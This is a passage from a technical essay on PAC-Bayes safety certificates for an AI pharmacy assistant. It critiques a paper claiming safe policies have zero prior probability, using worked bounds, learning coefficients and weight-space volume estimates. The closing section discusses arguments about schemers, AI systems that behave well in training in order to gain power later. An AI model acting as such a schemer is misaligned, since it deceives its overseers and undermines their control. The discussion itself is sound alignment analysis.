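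The two numbers measure different things. A search by random guessing takes about 1/p guesses, while the evidence needed to trust the result grows with ln(1/p). Buzaglo and colleagues analyse a learner for which both numbers are easy to see. The learner, called Guess and Check, draws hypotheses from the prior one after another and keeps the first that makes no error on the sample. If p is the prior probability of a hypothesis that is always right, the learner expects to make at most about 1/p draws. But Buzaglo and colleagues prove that the hypothesis it keeps has a risk below ε, with probability at least 1−δ, once the sample is larger than

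[ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε.

The number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/p because the learner has, in effect, chosen from a list of about 1/p hypotheses drawn before anyone looked at the data. For p = 10⁻⁶, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 2,489 cases. This is slightly more than in the table, but the guarantee applies to the single policy that the chain would deploy, whereas the table's guarantee applies only to an average over Q.

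Guess and Check would never finish with p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so random guessing is not a practical way to train networks. But a search method that uses the data to decide where to look next needn't try 1/p candidates, so a small p does not rule out learning from samples.

### Leaving some probability outside the safe set

A posterior with a small share η outside S has a lower divergence than one entirely on S. Whether this also lowers the limit depends on how often the unsafe policies give harmful answers. In this example, p = 10⁻⁶ and n = 2,123, so a posterior entirely on S has a limit of 0.010. The unsafe policies, weighted by the prior, are assumed to have given harmful answers to 30% of the sampled questions. The table shows the limit for each η, found by inverting kl for the posterior with the lowest divergence at that share.

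| Share on S | KL cost, nats | Empirical risk | Limit on L(Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 0.99 | 13.6 | 0.003 | 0.018 |
| 0.9 | 12.1 | 0.03 | 0.059 |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Moving 1% of the posterior out of S reduces the KL divergence by 0.19 nats, which is equivalent to about 19 cases, but nearly doubles the limit. Halving the share on S more than halves the KL divergence but makes the certificate useless. Roughly, each unit of probability moved out of S subtracts ln(1/p)/n, here 0.0065, and adds the harm rate of the unsafe policies, here 0.3. Moving probability out of S would start to lower the limit only if ln(1/p) were about a third of n, so this question also depends on how ln(1/p) compares with n.

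The outcome is different if the chain can put the remaining probability on unsafe policies that happen to have clean records, because these add nothing to the empirical risk.

### Fitting the sample without knowing the safe set

The sample sizes in the earlier table are calculated for a posterior with zero loss on the sample. A posterior with all its mass on S always meets this condition, but the chain can't list the members of S, so it can't condition the prior on S.

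The chain can instead condition the prior on a clean record. Buzaglo and colleagues note that the resulting posterior's divergence from the prior is ln(1/P(clean)), where P(clean) is the prior probability of the policies with no recorded errors. These policies include every member of S, so P(clean) is at least p and the divergence is at most ln(1/p). (Their paper has the inequality reversed, which must be a slip.) The chain can therefore get the certificates in the table, or better ones, without knowing which policies are in S. If it could compute P(clean), it wouldn't need to know p either.

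This posterior may put very little weight on S. Suppose p is one in a million, another 0.001 of the prior is on policies with a risk of 0.002, and all the others are so harmful that 1,000 questions rule them out. About 13.5% of the nearly safe group, by prior weight, will give no harmful answers to 1,000 questions. P(clean) is then about 0.000136, the divergence is 8.9 nats, and less than 1% of the posterior is on S. The bound limits this posterior's risk to 0.016, compared with 0.021 for a posterior entirely on S with the same sample, so the chain gets a lower limit by not concentrating on the safe set. That is reasonable for a bound on average risk, since the true average here is only 0.002. But if the chain is meant to reach zero risk, the lower limit is not evidence of progress towards it.

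The number of cases needed rises sharply if the posterior has nonzero empirical risk, and some recorded harm is normal for an ε-safe set. With p = 10⁻⁶ and an empirical risk of 0.005, establishing a risk limit of 0.01 takes about 14,400 cases, compared with 2,123 at zero empirical risk, because the sample must distinguish two nonzero rates that are close together. If the empirical risk is 0.01 or more, no sample is large enough to establish that limit.

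In such cases the chain has to weigh fit against divergence, and McAllester shows that a simple rule is nearly optimal for the square-root bound when the loss and the prior vary smoothly with the weights. The chain picks a level of empirical risk and conditions the prior on the policies whose empirical risk lies between that level and 1/n above it. Lowering the level reduces the recorded harm but usually leaves fewer policies, which raises the divergence. The best level minimises the sum of the two terms in the bound, and apart from small terms in 1/n and ln n, no other posterior gives a smaller bound.

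The certificate requires these sample sizes, but a learner may do well with far fewer cases. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) studies learners that choose at random among the parameter settings that fit the data exactly. For the models it covers, the error becomes zero with probability 1 after a number of cases that depends on the dimensions of the sets involved. When only one setting is correct, that number is at most one more than the dimension of the parameter space, however small the prior probability of the region around the correct setting.

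## What follows when the prior probability of the safe set is exactly zero

The sample sizes in the previous section assumed that the safe set has positive prior probability. When P(S) = 0, the KL cost is infinite, and by Yao's theorem no learner with a finite dataset can guarantee zero risk.

### Yao's theorem

The theorem appears under two numbers in the paper, 5.7 in one appendix and 5.8 in the main text and a second appendix. The two appendix proofs differ only in the results they cite for the first of these assumptions:

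1. The safe set has no prior probability, so P(S) = 0.
2. Every hypothesis outside S has a risk of at least ε_min, where ε_min is some positive number.

With ε_min = 0.001, the second assumption means that a pharmacy policy either never gives a harmful answer or gives one at least once in a thousand questions.

The proof takes four steps. Write U for the hypotheses outside S.

1. Split the risk of the posterior into two parts, L(Q) = ∫_S L(h) dQ + ∫_U L(h) dQ. The first part is zero, because every policy in S has zero risk.
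2. In the second part every policy has a risk of at least ε_min, so L(Q) ≥ ε_min · (1 − Q(S)).
3. By the PAC-Bayes inequality, KL(Q‖P) must be finite when the dataset is finite. A finite divergence requires Q to be absolutely continuous with respect to P, and since P(S) = 0, it follows that Q(S) = 0.
4. Therefore L(Q) ≥ ε_min.

Steps 1 and 2 are sound, and step 4 follows from the others. Step 3 is correct that a finite divergence implies Q(S) = 0, but wrong that the PAC-Bayes inequality implies a finite divergence.

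The theorem in the main text is correct because it includes the condition "if KL(Q‖P) is finite". The appendices, however, assume that any finite dataset guarantees this condition, and so extend the conclusion to every learning algorithm.

### Cromwell's rule

The correct part of the theorem covers a large family of learners. For a Bayesian, the posterior probability of S is

∫_S likelihood dP / ∫ likelihood dP,

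and the numerator is zero whenever P(S) is zero. The same goes for the posterior that reweights the prior by exp(−β L̂(h)), which Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, call the Gibbs posterior.

The statistician Dennis Lindley drew on this fact to recommend reserving probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that logic alone settles. He called this *Cromwell's rule*, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. For example, Lindley thought the claim that the moon is made of green cheese deserved a small probability, perhaps one in a million, because someone who gave it zero would remain unconvinced even if astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

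More data would not help a Bayesian whose prior gives S zero probability, because the numerator above is zero for any number of cases and in the limit of infinitely many. So although Yao presents the theorem as a result about finite data, the correct part of it doesn't depend on the data being finite.

Giving the exact truth a prior probability of zero doesn't necessarily prevent a Bayesian from learning a close approximation to it. Take a fair coin and a prior that spreads its probability evenly over all possible biases between 0 and 1. The prior probability that the bias is exactly 0.5 is zero, and the posterior probability stays zero however often the coin is tossed. But after 10,000 tosses with 5,000 heads, the posterior gives 95% of its probability to biases within 0.01 of 0.5. After a million tosses with the same share of heads, that range narrows to within 0.001.

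Learning is possible even when the exact target has prior probability zero. People can learn the bias of a coin, or any other continuous quantity, although no prior can give positive probability to each of the uncountably many numbers between 0 and 1. A prior can give positive probability to every interval, however short, and that is the sensible form of Cromwell's rule for a continuum of hypotheses.

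### An infinite divergence is allowed

The PAC-Bayes inequality holds trivially when KL(Q‖P) is infinite, so nobody can use it to prove that KL(Q‖P) is finite.

Learners with infinite divergence are also common, since standard training of a neural network produces one exact setting of the weights, and a smooth prior gives any single setting probability zero. If step 3 of Yao's proof were right, training could never produce those weights.

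A small example satisfies both of Yao's assumptions but contradicts the conclusion. Suppose the correct dose of a medicine is always the patient's weight times a fixed number θ, and any other dose counts as harmful. The policies are the values of θ between 0 and 1, the prior is uniform, and the correct value is 0.5. Then S contains only θ = 0.5 and has prior probability zero. Every other policy gives every patient the wrong dose, so ε_min = 1. According to the appendix version of the theorem, no learner can achieve a risk below 1.

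Suppose a pharmacist writes down the correct dose for one patient, 30 units for a weight of 60. A learner that divides 30 by 60 gets θ = 0.5 and has zero risk after this single case. Its divergence from the uniform prior is infinite, so this prior gives no PAC-Bayes certificate even though the policy is correct.

A learner that reweights the prior by exp(−β L̂(h)) does as badly as the theorem predicts. All values of θ except 0.5 have an empirical risk of 1, so they get the same factor, and the posterior equals the prior after any number of cases. The first learner succeeds because it computes a candidate from the data, while this one can only reweight candidates by their empirical risk.

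(A Bayesian who knew that the pharmacist's doses were exact would side with the first learner. Conditioning on the recorded dose leaves only θ = 0.5. The rule of multiplying by the likelihood doesn't cover this case, because each value of θ predicts a different exact dose and there is no common likelihood function to multiply by.)

### When the two assumptions conflict

The dosing example is artificial because, in it, a dose off by a billionth does as much harm as one off by half. In many ordinary settings, Yao's two assumptions can't both be true unless S is empty.

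In the simplest case, the prior covers a countable list of policies and gives each one positive probability. P(S) is then zero only if no policy on the list is safe. This applies to any network that runs on a computer, since the computer stores each weight with a limited number of digits. A network with a million 16-bit weights has at most 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ settings. Under a uniform prior over these, the KL divergence for one exact setting is about 11 million nats, which is large but finite.

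The assumptions also conflict when the risk varies continuously with the weights and the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of some safe policy h, however small. The risk at h is zero, so by continuity every policy close enough to h has risk below ε_min. Under the second assumption, only policies in S have risk this low, so these policies are all in S. But together they have positive prior probability, which contradicts P(S) = 0.

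If the weights can take any real values and the risk is continuous in them, the second assumption can hold only if all policies are safe or none is, whatever the prior. Moving the weights gradually from a safe policy to an unsafe one would take the risk through every value in between, including ε_min/2, and the second assumption rules out any policy with that risk.

In a theorem elsewhere in the paper, Yao assumes a continuous risk and concludes that the ε-safe set has measure zero for every positive ε. That conclusion can't be right if ε is a harm rate, as the paper defines it, because every policy has a harm rate of at most 1 and so belongs to the ε-safe set for ε = 1.

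Continuity is a reasonable assumption for a language model that samples each word from the probabilities it computes, because these probabilities and the expected loss change smoothly with the weights. But if the model never rounds a probability down to zero, it can produce any text, including harmful text, so S is empty and P(S) = 0 under any prior. Different settings of the weights may still bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero. If they do, no positive ε_min exists, and the theorem does not apply.

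Both assumptions can hold with a non-empty S in two kinds of situation. In the first, harm jumps, as in the dosing example, where even the smallest departure from the right policy brings a large risk. This also happens in real software, where a password check with one wrong character fails completely, although the candidates there form a countable list.

The prior can also have a gap. Suppose the right policy is a threshold of 0.5 and the risk is the distance from it, but the prior covers only thresholds from 0.6 to 1. Thresholds between 0.5 and 0.6 technically violate the second assumption, but the proof still holds because any posterior with finite KL divergence from the prior gives them no probability. Every such posterior has a risk of at least 0.1, and with more data the Bayesian posterior concentrates near 0.6.

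This suggests a better version of the theorem, which drops S. Let r be the largest number such that the policies with risk below r have a total prior probability of zero. Then every posterior with finite KL divergence has a risk of at least r. In the dosing example r is 1, with the gap in the prior it is 0.1, and for a uniform prior over all thresholds from 0 to 1 it is zero. To check whether a prior rules out a target such as one harmful answer in a thousand, the chain should therefore use the prior probability of the ε-safe set at ε = 0.001, because the probability of S can be zero whether or not it does.

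### A threshold under a uniform prior

The threshold example is simple enough to work out completely. Suppose the chain gives each question a score between 0 and 1 for how much medical judgement it needs, and the scores of incoming questions are spread evenly over that range. The assistant should answer questions with scores below 0.5 and refer the rest to a pharmacist. A policy is a threshold θ, and it makes a mistake whenever the score falls between θ and 0.5. If the chain counts both unnecessary referrals and missed referrals as harm, the risk is

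L(θ) = |θ − 0.5|.

If the prior is uniform on [0, 1] and the safe set is the single point 0.5, the safe set has a prior probability of zero. The ε-safe set, the interval from 0.5 − ε to 0.5 + ε, has a prior probability of 2ε and a KL cost of ln(1/(2ε)).

| ε | Prior probability of the ε-safe set | KL cost, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 3.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 6.2 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 13.1 |
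| 0 | 0 | infinite |

Each tenfold reduction in ε adds 2.3 nats to the KL divergence, which becomes infinite only at ε = 0. At ε = 0.001, the divergence is less than the 6.9 nats for a set with a prior probability of one in a thousand.

The chain doesn't know that the right threshold is 0.5, but it can condition the prior on a clean record, as in the previous section. With 10,000 questions, the nearest scores on either side of 0.5 will typically be about 0.0001 away from it. If they are exactly that far away, the thresholds with clean records form an interval of width 0.0002. Spreading the posterior evenly over this interval costs ln 5,000 = 8.5 nats, and the formula for a clean record gives a limit of

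(8.5 + 8.3)/10,000 = 0.0017

with 95% confidence. The true average risk of this posterior is 0.00005. As the sample grows, both numbers go to zero, although the posterior gives S a probability of zero at every sample size. Yao's bound on the risk has no force here, since thresholds close to 0.5 have risks close to zero and there is no positive ε_min.

The even spread of scores matters for this result. According to Amit and colleagues, Livni and Moran proved that, for problems of this type, KL-based bounds can't give a useful guarantee that holds for every distribution of scores.

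A different learner reaches the safe set itself by rounding the midpoint of the interval of clean thresholds to the nearest hundredth. With 1,000 questions, the midpoint is within 0.005 of the correct threshold in all but about one sample in 23,000. When it is, the learner outputs exactly 0.5, so its risk is zero, but its divergence from the uniform prior is infinite. The rounding works only because the correct threshold is a multiple of 0.01.

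One way the chain can still get a certificate for this learner is to choose a different prior before the test, such as one that gives equal probability to the 101 thresholds 0.00, 0.01, ..., 1.00. The KL term for the output is then ln 101 = 4.6 nats, and 1,000 clean answers give a limit of 0.012. The learner, its data and its output are the same under both priors, so whether P(S) is zero depends on the prior the chain chooses for the analysis.

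The chain could also keep the uniform prior and use a bound without KL divergence. Amit and colleagues prove one in terms of the *total variation distance* D(Q, P), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P give to the same set. With probability at least 1−δ, every posterior satisfies

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √( u² · D(Q, P) + ln(2n/δ)/(2(n−1)) ).

Here u is a limit on the gap between risk and empirical risk that holds for all hypotheses at once with confidence 1−δ/2. The distance between Q and P is never more than 1, even when Q puts all its probability on a single point to which P gave none. The bound requires a value for u, and for large neural networks the known values are too high to be useful. For thresholds, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which describes how fast an empirical distribution approaches the true one, gives u = 0.094 for 1,000 questions,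 and the bound comes to 0.12. This is ten times the limit from the prior on hundredths, but it applies to a posterior for which the KL bound gives no limit.

### Thin sets in many dimensions

A single threshold is one number, and a network has millions. Suppose the chain's policy has a separate threshold for each of k medicines, all equally common in the questions, and the correct threshold is always 0.5. The risk is now the average of the k distances |θᵢ − 0.5|. With independent uniform priors, the ε-safe set has a prior probability of

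(2kε)ᵏ / k!

as long as kε is at most 0.5. The cost is the logarithm of the inverse.

| Number of thresholds, k | KL cost at ε = 0.001, nats | KL cost at ε = 10⁻⁶, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 54 | 123 |
| 100 | 525 | 1,215 |

The KL divergence is roughly proportional to k and grows by k · ln(1000), or 6.9k nats, for each thousandfold reduction in ε, so the sample has to grow with it. With 100 thresholds and 100,000 questions, each medicine gets about 1,000 questions, and the clean thresholds for each typically form an interval of width 0.002. If all the intervals have that width and are centred on 0.5, a posterior spread over them has a KL divergence of 621 nats from the prior. The PAC-Bayes bound on its average risk is then 0.0063, while its true average risk is 0.0005.

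Suppose the policy has a million more parameters that affect only its tone. They don't change the risk, so the safe set S includes every combination of them and is now a million-dimensional set in a space with 1,000,100 dimensions. But the ε-safe set has the same prior probability as before, so with k = 100 the KL cost is still 525 nats at ε = 0.001. The cost depends on the *codimension* of S, the number of dimensions in which a policy has to be exactly right. This equals the number of parameters minus the dimension of S, here 100.

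More generally, if S is a smooth surface of codimension k and the prior density is smooth and positive around it, the region within a small distance r of S has prior probability roughly proportional to rᵏ. The KL cost depends on how fast the risk rises as the policy moves away from S. If the risk is proportional to the distance, as with the thresholds, r is proportional to ε and the KL cost grows like k · ln(1/ε). If the risk is proportional to the square of the distance, r is proportional to √ε and the KL cost grows like (k/2) · ln(1/ε). For a single threshold with risk (θ − 0.5)², the KL cost at ε = 0.001 is 2.8 nats instead of 6.2, because more thresholds have risk of at most ε.

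### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* extends this calculation to sets that aren't smooth surfaces. The theory deals with models in which many settings of the parameters produce the same behaviour. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, state its central fact in terms of volume. As ε goes to zero, the volume of the parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum behaves like

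V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(m−1),

where c is a constant, m is a positive whole number and λ, the *learning coefficient*, is a positive rational number. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) weights the volume by the prior. If the loss measures harm, its minimum is zero and V(ε) takes in the whole parameter space, then V(ε) is the prior probability of the ε-safe set. The KL cost of that set is therefore

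−ln V(ε) ≈ λ ln(1/ε) − (m−1) ln ln(1/ε) − ln c.

Lau and colleagues say that when m is 1, halving an already small ε requires about λ more bits. In the one-threshold example, halving ε halves the prior probability of the ε-safe set, which adds one bit, so λ = 1.

There is a second way to find λ, which doesn't involve measuring any volumes. Wang and Yang define it for general losses through the function

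ζ(s) = ∫ L(θ)ˢ dP(θ),

extended to negative s. The learning coefficient is the distance from zero to the nearest point at which this function becomes infinite. For one threshold under the uniform prior, ζ(s) = 0.5ˢ/(s+1), which becomes infinite at s = −1 and again gives λ = 1. With the squared risk the denominator is 2s + 1, so λ = ½.

In the smooth quadratic case from before, where the optimal parameters form a smooth surface of codimension k, λ is k/2. In a *regular* model, where the parameters are identifiable and the loss is close to quadratic around its minimum, the minimum is a single point, so k equals the number of parameters d and λ is d/2. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) defines the local coefficient as half of a threshold computed from the equations that define the set of optimal parameters. For k independent equations that threshold is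 k, so the coefficient is again k/2.

The coefficient can be much lower where the set has corners or crossings, or where the loss is unusually flat. Lau and colleagues compare two losses with two parameters each. The loss w₁² + w₂² is zero only at the origin, and λ is 1. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes, and near the axis w₂ = 0 it rises only with the fourth power of the distance, so λ is ¼. Reducing ε from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ adds about 6.9 nats to the KL term for the first loss and 1.7 for the second. The set with zero loss has a prior probability of exactly zero in both cases, so P(S) does not reflect this difference.

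Wang and Yang bring the learning coefficient into PAC-Bayes bounds for the Gibbs posterior. The idea is visible in an inequality they take from Alquier. If the variance of the loss is at most a constant times its mean, which is always true for losses between 0 and 1 when S is not empty, then with a small enough learning rate the risk of the Gibbs posterior, averaged over samples, is at most

2 · [ L(Q) + C · KL(Q‖P)/n ]

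for any Q fixed in advance, where C is a constant. We can take Q to be the prior conditioned on the ε-safe set, with ε = 1/n. Its risk is at most 1/n, and its KL cost is about λ ln n. The Gibbs posterior therefore has an average risk of at most about

2 · (1 + C λ ln n)/n,

leaving out the smaller terms in the cost. This goes to zero as n grows, whether or not P(S) is zero. The infinite cost of S never enters the calculation, because the target moves closer to S only as fast as the sample can pay for it.

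The learning coefficient is still hard to compute for a real assistant. Exact values are known only for particular singular models, according to *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (Kurumadani, 2024), which adds a formula for many of the points where the set of optimal parameters is smooth. Lau and colleagues estimate the local coefficient by sampling around a trained network and measuring how much the loss rises, and have applied this method to networks with up to 100 million parameters.

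Even an exact λ would leave out the constant c, which can matter more than λ at a finite ε such as 0.001. In the example with 100 thresholds, λ ln(1/ε) is 691 nats at ε = 0.001, but the actual cost is 525 nats. For this reason, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the volume itself, not just the rate at which it shrinks.

Another difficulty is that λ depends on the loss and the distribution of data. Researchers usually estimate it for the loss the network was trained on, such as the error in predicting the next word. A low λ for that loss means the prior gives a good deal of probability to networks that predict nearly as well as the trained one. To learn how much probability the prior gives to policies that rarely do harm, the chain would have to estimate λ again with the pharmacist's marks as the loss.

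## How much prior probability safe hypotheses have

A KL cost is only as reliable as the prior probability used to calculate it. Yao supports the premise that safe policies are improbable with a count of functions, a theorem about volumes in weight space and a simulation. These give very different KL costs. The count gives one that depends on input size, the theorem implies an infinite one, and the simulation gives 5.6 nats.

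### Counting functions

Suppose the pharmacy chain reduces each question to four warning signs, each present or absent: the customer is a child, is pregnant, takes other medicines, or asks about a high dose. The policy either answers the question or refers it to a pharmacist. Four signs give 2⁴ = 16 kinds of question, and a policy can answer or refer each kind, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 policies. If only one is safe and the prior is uniform, that policy has a prior probability of 1 in 65,536.

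There are 2^(2^m) yes-or-no functions of m input bits, so a single safe function has a share of 2^(−2^m) and a KL cost of 2^m · ln 2 nats, or 11 nats for m = 4, 710 for m = 10 and about 744 million for m = 30. This formula holds only if m is the number of bits in an input. Yao defines a system's expressiveness as the number of inputs on which it can compute any yes-or-no function. With m inputs there are only 2^m such functions, so m = 10 gives a share of 1 in 1,024, while the proof gives 1 in 10³⁰⁸.

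Much of the scarcity comes from assuming a single safe function, so that every kind of question has one harmful response and one harmless one. If only k kinds of question are dangerous, and either response to the others is harmless, the safe share of the prior is 2^(−k), however many input bits there are. With m = 10 and ten dangerous kinds out of 1,024, the KL term falls from 710 nats to 6.9. Tolerating a few mistakes helps much less. If all 1,024 kinds are dangerous but a policy may get up to ten of them wrong, the KL term is still 656 nats.

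The rest comes from the uniform prior, which amounts to tossing a fair coin for each kind of question, so marks on some kinds carry no information about the others. Networks with random weights don't produce functions uniformly. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, review evidence that random weights produce some functions many orders of magnitude more often than others, and that a function's probability falls roughly exponentially with its complexity.

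A prior that gives more weight to simple functions would favour the policy that refers every question, which matches Yao's example of a safe function, one that outputs 0 for every input. It would give much less probability to a policy with thousands of arbitrary exceptions. Yao describes safety as "a highly compressible concept and thus rare" but argues elsewhere that safety rules are too incompressible for any feasible network to store. If safety were highly compressible, this prior would make it common.

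### Volume in weight space

Yao's Theorem 5.1 concerns networks of ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. According to the theorem, the *robustly ε-safe* networks have Lebesgue measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in the space of weights. Any prior with a smooth density would then give them zero probability.

Here ε is a distance between inputs, not a harm rate. A policy is robustly ε-safe if it avoids catastrophe on every input and on every other input within a distance ε of it. The proof turns this into the condition that the *safety margin* M(w) is at least ε, where M(w) is the smallest distance from any input to the decision boundary of the network with weights w.

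The proof is by contradiction. If the safe set had positive volume, it would contain *density points*, which are points where the safe set's share of a ball centered on the point approaches 100% as the ball shrinks. Yao takes such a point w₀ and moves the weights in the direction that reduces the margin fastest, until the margin is below ε. This is supposed to produce an unsafe network arbitrarily close to w₀, and Yao concludes that w₀ can't be a density point.

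But the unsafe network is arbitrarily close to w₀ only if the margin at w₀ is exactly ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the margin at w₀ is 0.3. Yao's proof treats the margin as a continuous function of the weights, so the margin stays above 0.1 in some small ball around w₀. Every network in that ball is robustly safe, and the ball has positive volume. A single network with a margin above ε is therefore enough to refute the theorem.

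The contradiction would not follow even if every ball contained an unsafe network, because the safe set only has to fill nearly all of a small ball around a density point. For example, every interval contains rational numbers, yet the irrational numbers account for its whole length. If the gradient of the margin is never zero, the argument can show that the networks with a margin of exactly ε, which form the surface of the safe region, take up no volume.

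A small network is enough to show that the region itself can be large. With one hidden unit, the network computes the score

v · max(0, wx + a) + b

for an input x, and it gives a harmful answer when the score is positive. If v and b are both negative, the score is negative for every x, and no change to the input can make it positive. When the weights are independent draws from distributions symmetric around zero, this happens a quarter of the time. The robustly safe networks then have a prior probability of at least ¼ for every ε, and a KL cost of at most 1.4 nats. With k hidden units, it is enough that the k outgoing weights and b are all negative, so the cost is at most (k+1) · ln 2, or 694 nats for 1,000 units.

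These networks are safe because they never answer anything. The set of policies that are both safe and useful is smaller, but the theorem doesn't require usefulness. Adding that requirement would still leave a nonzero volume, as long as some useful network meets every condition with some margin.

Yao also argues that training almost never reaches the safe set, because a curve generally misses a set that has at least two fewer dimensions than the space around it. Yao assumes as an axiom that the safe set has this low a dimension. In the example above, the safe set has as many dimensions as the space, so a training path can enter it.

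The simulation uses a simpler notion of safety, counting a policy as safe if its hazard probability is below a chosen threshold of 0.01. Yao sampled 50,000 linear policies at random and calculated the hazard probability of each. The most common values were around 0.05 to 0.08, and 186 policies (0.372%) were safe. Yao presents this as support for the measure-zero result, but if safe policies had measure zero in the simulation, the sample would almost surely have contained none.

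A prior probability of 0.00372 has a KL cost of ln(1/0.00372) = 5.6 nats, ± 0.15 for sampling error. Suppose the chain puts its whole posterior on the safe policies and records harm in 1% of its test cases. Inverting kl gives about 4,320 as the number of cases the chain needs to show with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 0.02. If the divergence were zero, it would need about 2,430. In this simulation, the chain therefore needs about 1,900 more marked answers because safe policies are scarce.

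This doesn't show that safe policies are common in large networks. The share depends on the number of weights and the distributions of weights and inputs, none of which the figure's caption gives.

### Measured volumes

Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, estimated the volume around real trained networks in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They started from a trained network and asked how probable it is that random initialisation, which sets the weights before training, would land on a network nearby that behaves almost identically. "Almost identically" meant that the predictions of the two networks differed by less than 0.01 nats of KL divergence on average. (This divergence is between predictions for the same input, not between distributions over hypotheses.)

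Scherlis and Belrose's method picks random directions in weight space and searches along each one for the distance at which the behaviour has changed by 0.01 nats. In n dimensions, volume grows with the nth power of distance, so a few unusually long directions account for nearly all of it, and a random sample almost always misses them. The method therefore samples flat directions more often, using the training algorithm's record of how steep the loss is along each weight, and then corrects for the uneven sampling. The estimates still tend to be too low. Large overestimates are very unlikely, because by Markov's inequality the probability of overestimating by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k.

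For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability is one in 10^360,000,000, which is a KL cost of 829 million nats. With no failures, the chain would need about 82 billion cases to bring the limit on the risk down to 0.01.

The figure is less informative than it looks. It comes to about 27 nats per weight for landing anywhere in the neighbourhood, more than twice the 11 nats per weight needed to specify one exact setting of the network under a uniform prior over 16-bit weights. An underestimate of the volume may explain part of the gap. The initialisation distribution may also be a poor prior for a trained network, since it concentrates near zero and gives large weights very little probability.

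The estimate of 829 million nats is for obtaining Pythia 31M specifically, with all its facts, errors and habits of style. A safe assistant only has to avoid harm, and very different networks can do that. If Pythia 31M were safe, the prior probability of its neighbourhood would be a lower bound on P(S), but P(S) could be larger by an enormous factor.

The volume also depends on the cutoff. For Pythia 31M, it shrank roughly as the cutoff to the power n/2, as it would in a regular model with n parameters. Reducing the cutoff from 0.01 to 0.0001 would therefore add about 71 million nats. Scherlis and Belrose note that studies of the learning coefficient find lower exponents, and they suspect the difference comes from their using predictions instead of training loss, or from their Gaussian prior.

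They also compared a normal image classifier with 3.4 million weights to a "poisoned" one, trained with an extra term that rewarded errors on a held-out set of images. The poisoned network fitted its training data but did worse on new images. Its neighbourhood was smaller, even when they measured it on clean training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. Random weights therefore seem to favour networks that generalise, whereas counting every function equally would favour networks that don't.

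But these are volumes around individual networks, while P(S) is a total over all the networks in S. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that networks of one kind can together occupy a large volume, even if each has a small neighbourhood, if there are enough of them.

Pakman and colleagues estimated such totals to test their version of the *volume hypothesis*, which holds that, among the weight settings that fit the training data perfectly, those that generalise well take up most of the volume. Earlier experiments had given conflicting results. Peleg and Hein ran Guess and Check on up to 32 training examples and found that the networks it kept generalised worse than networks trained by gradient descent. Yang and colleagues used much larger training sets and found that typical networks that fit the data often generalised at least as well as trained ones.

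Pakman and colleagues found that the advantage of gradient descent over a randomly chosen network that fit the training data generally shrank as the training set grew, which would explain why the earlier experiments disagreed. Their networks had 75,958 to 151,862 weights, each −1 or +1, and their training sets had 30, 300 and 600 images of handwritten digits or clothes. They estimated how many weight settings had each combination of training and test accuracy by running a random walk through the settings. Each visit to a combination added a penalty that made the walk less likely to return to it. Once the visits had evened out, they calculated the estimate from the accumulated penalties.

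The architecture also matters. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) proved that in matrix factorisation, a standard simplified model of a neural network, networks chosen at random from those that fit the training data generalise worse as width increases and better as depth increases. So even with random weights, an estimate of a safe hypothesis's prior probability for one architecture may not carry over to another.

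All of these experiments measured accuracy or similarity of behaviour, not harm, so none of them gives an estimate of P(S).

### Counting schemers

A PAC-Bayes bound holds for any prior fixed before the test, but anyone who wants to predict which policy training will produce needs a prior that describes training. Scherlis and Belrose write the probability that training ends in a region A of weight space as a product,

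P(A) · r(A),

where P(A) is the probability of starting in A and r(A) is the average factor by which training raises or lowers the probability density there. For two regions that fit the training data equally well, a count of policies is at best a guess at the ratio of the first factors. It gives no information about the second.

This distinction is central to a dispute about *schemers*, AI systems that behave well during training in order to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a counting argument for expecting them. If behaving well in training is a good way to gain power, a system with almost any long-term goal has a reason to do it. The goals that would make a system behave well without scheming are much more specific. According to the argument, schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the systems that do well in training, and other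 things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith puts more trust in a "hazy" version, in which the many ways of ending up with a schemer only justify taking the possibility seriously.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions from pairs to sums. Training on 992 problems fixes only 992 of the answers. Under a uniform prior over the remaining functions, correct addition has a KL cost of about 990 million nats, and nearly all of the probability is on functions that get the other problems wrong. Yet networks trained on this task do generalise. The poisoned classifiers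 show that some networks fit the training data and fail elsewhere, but ordinary training doesn't produce them.

This is also a strong objection to using Yao's Boolean count to predict training results, because that count uses the same uniform prior over functions.

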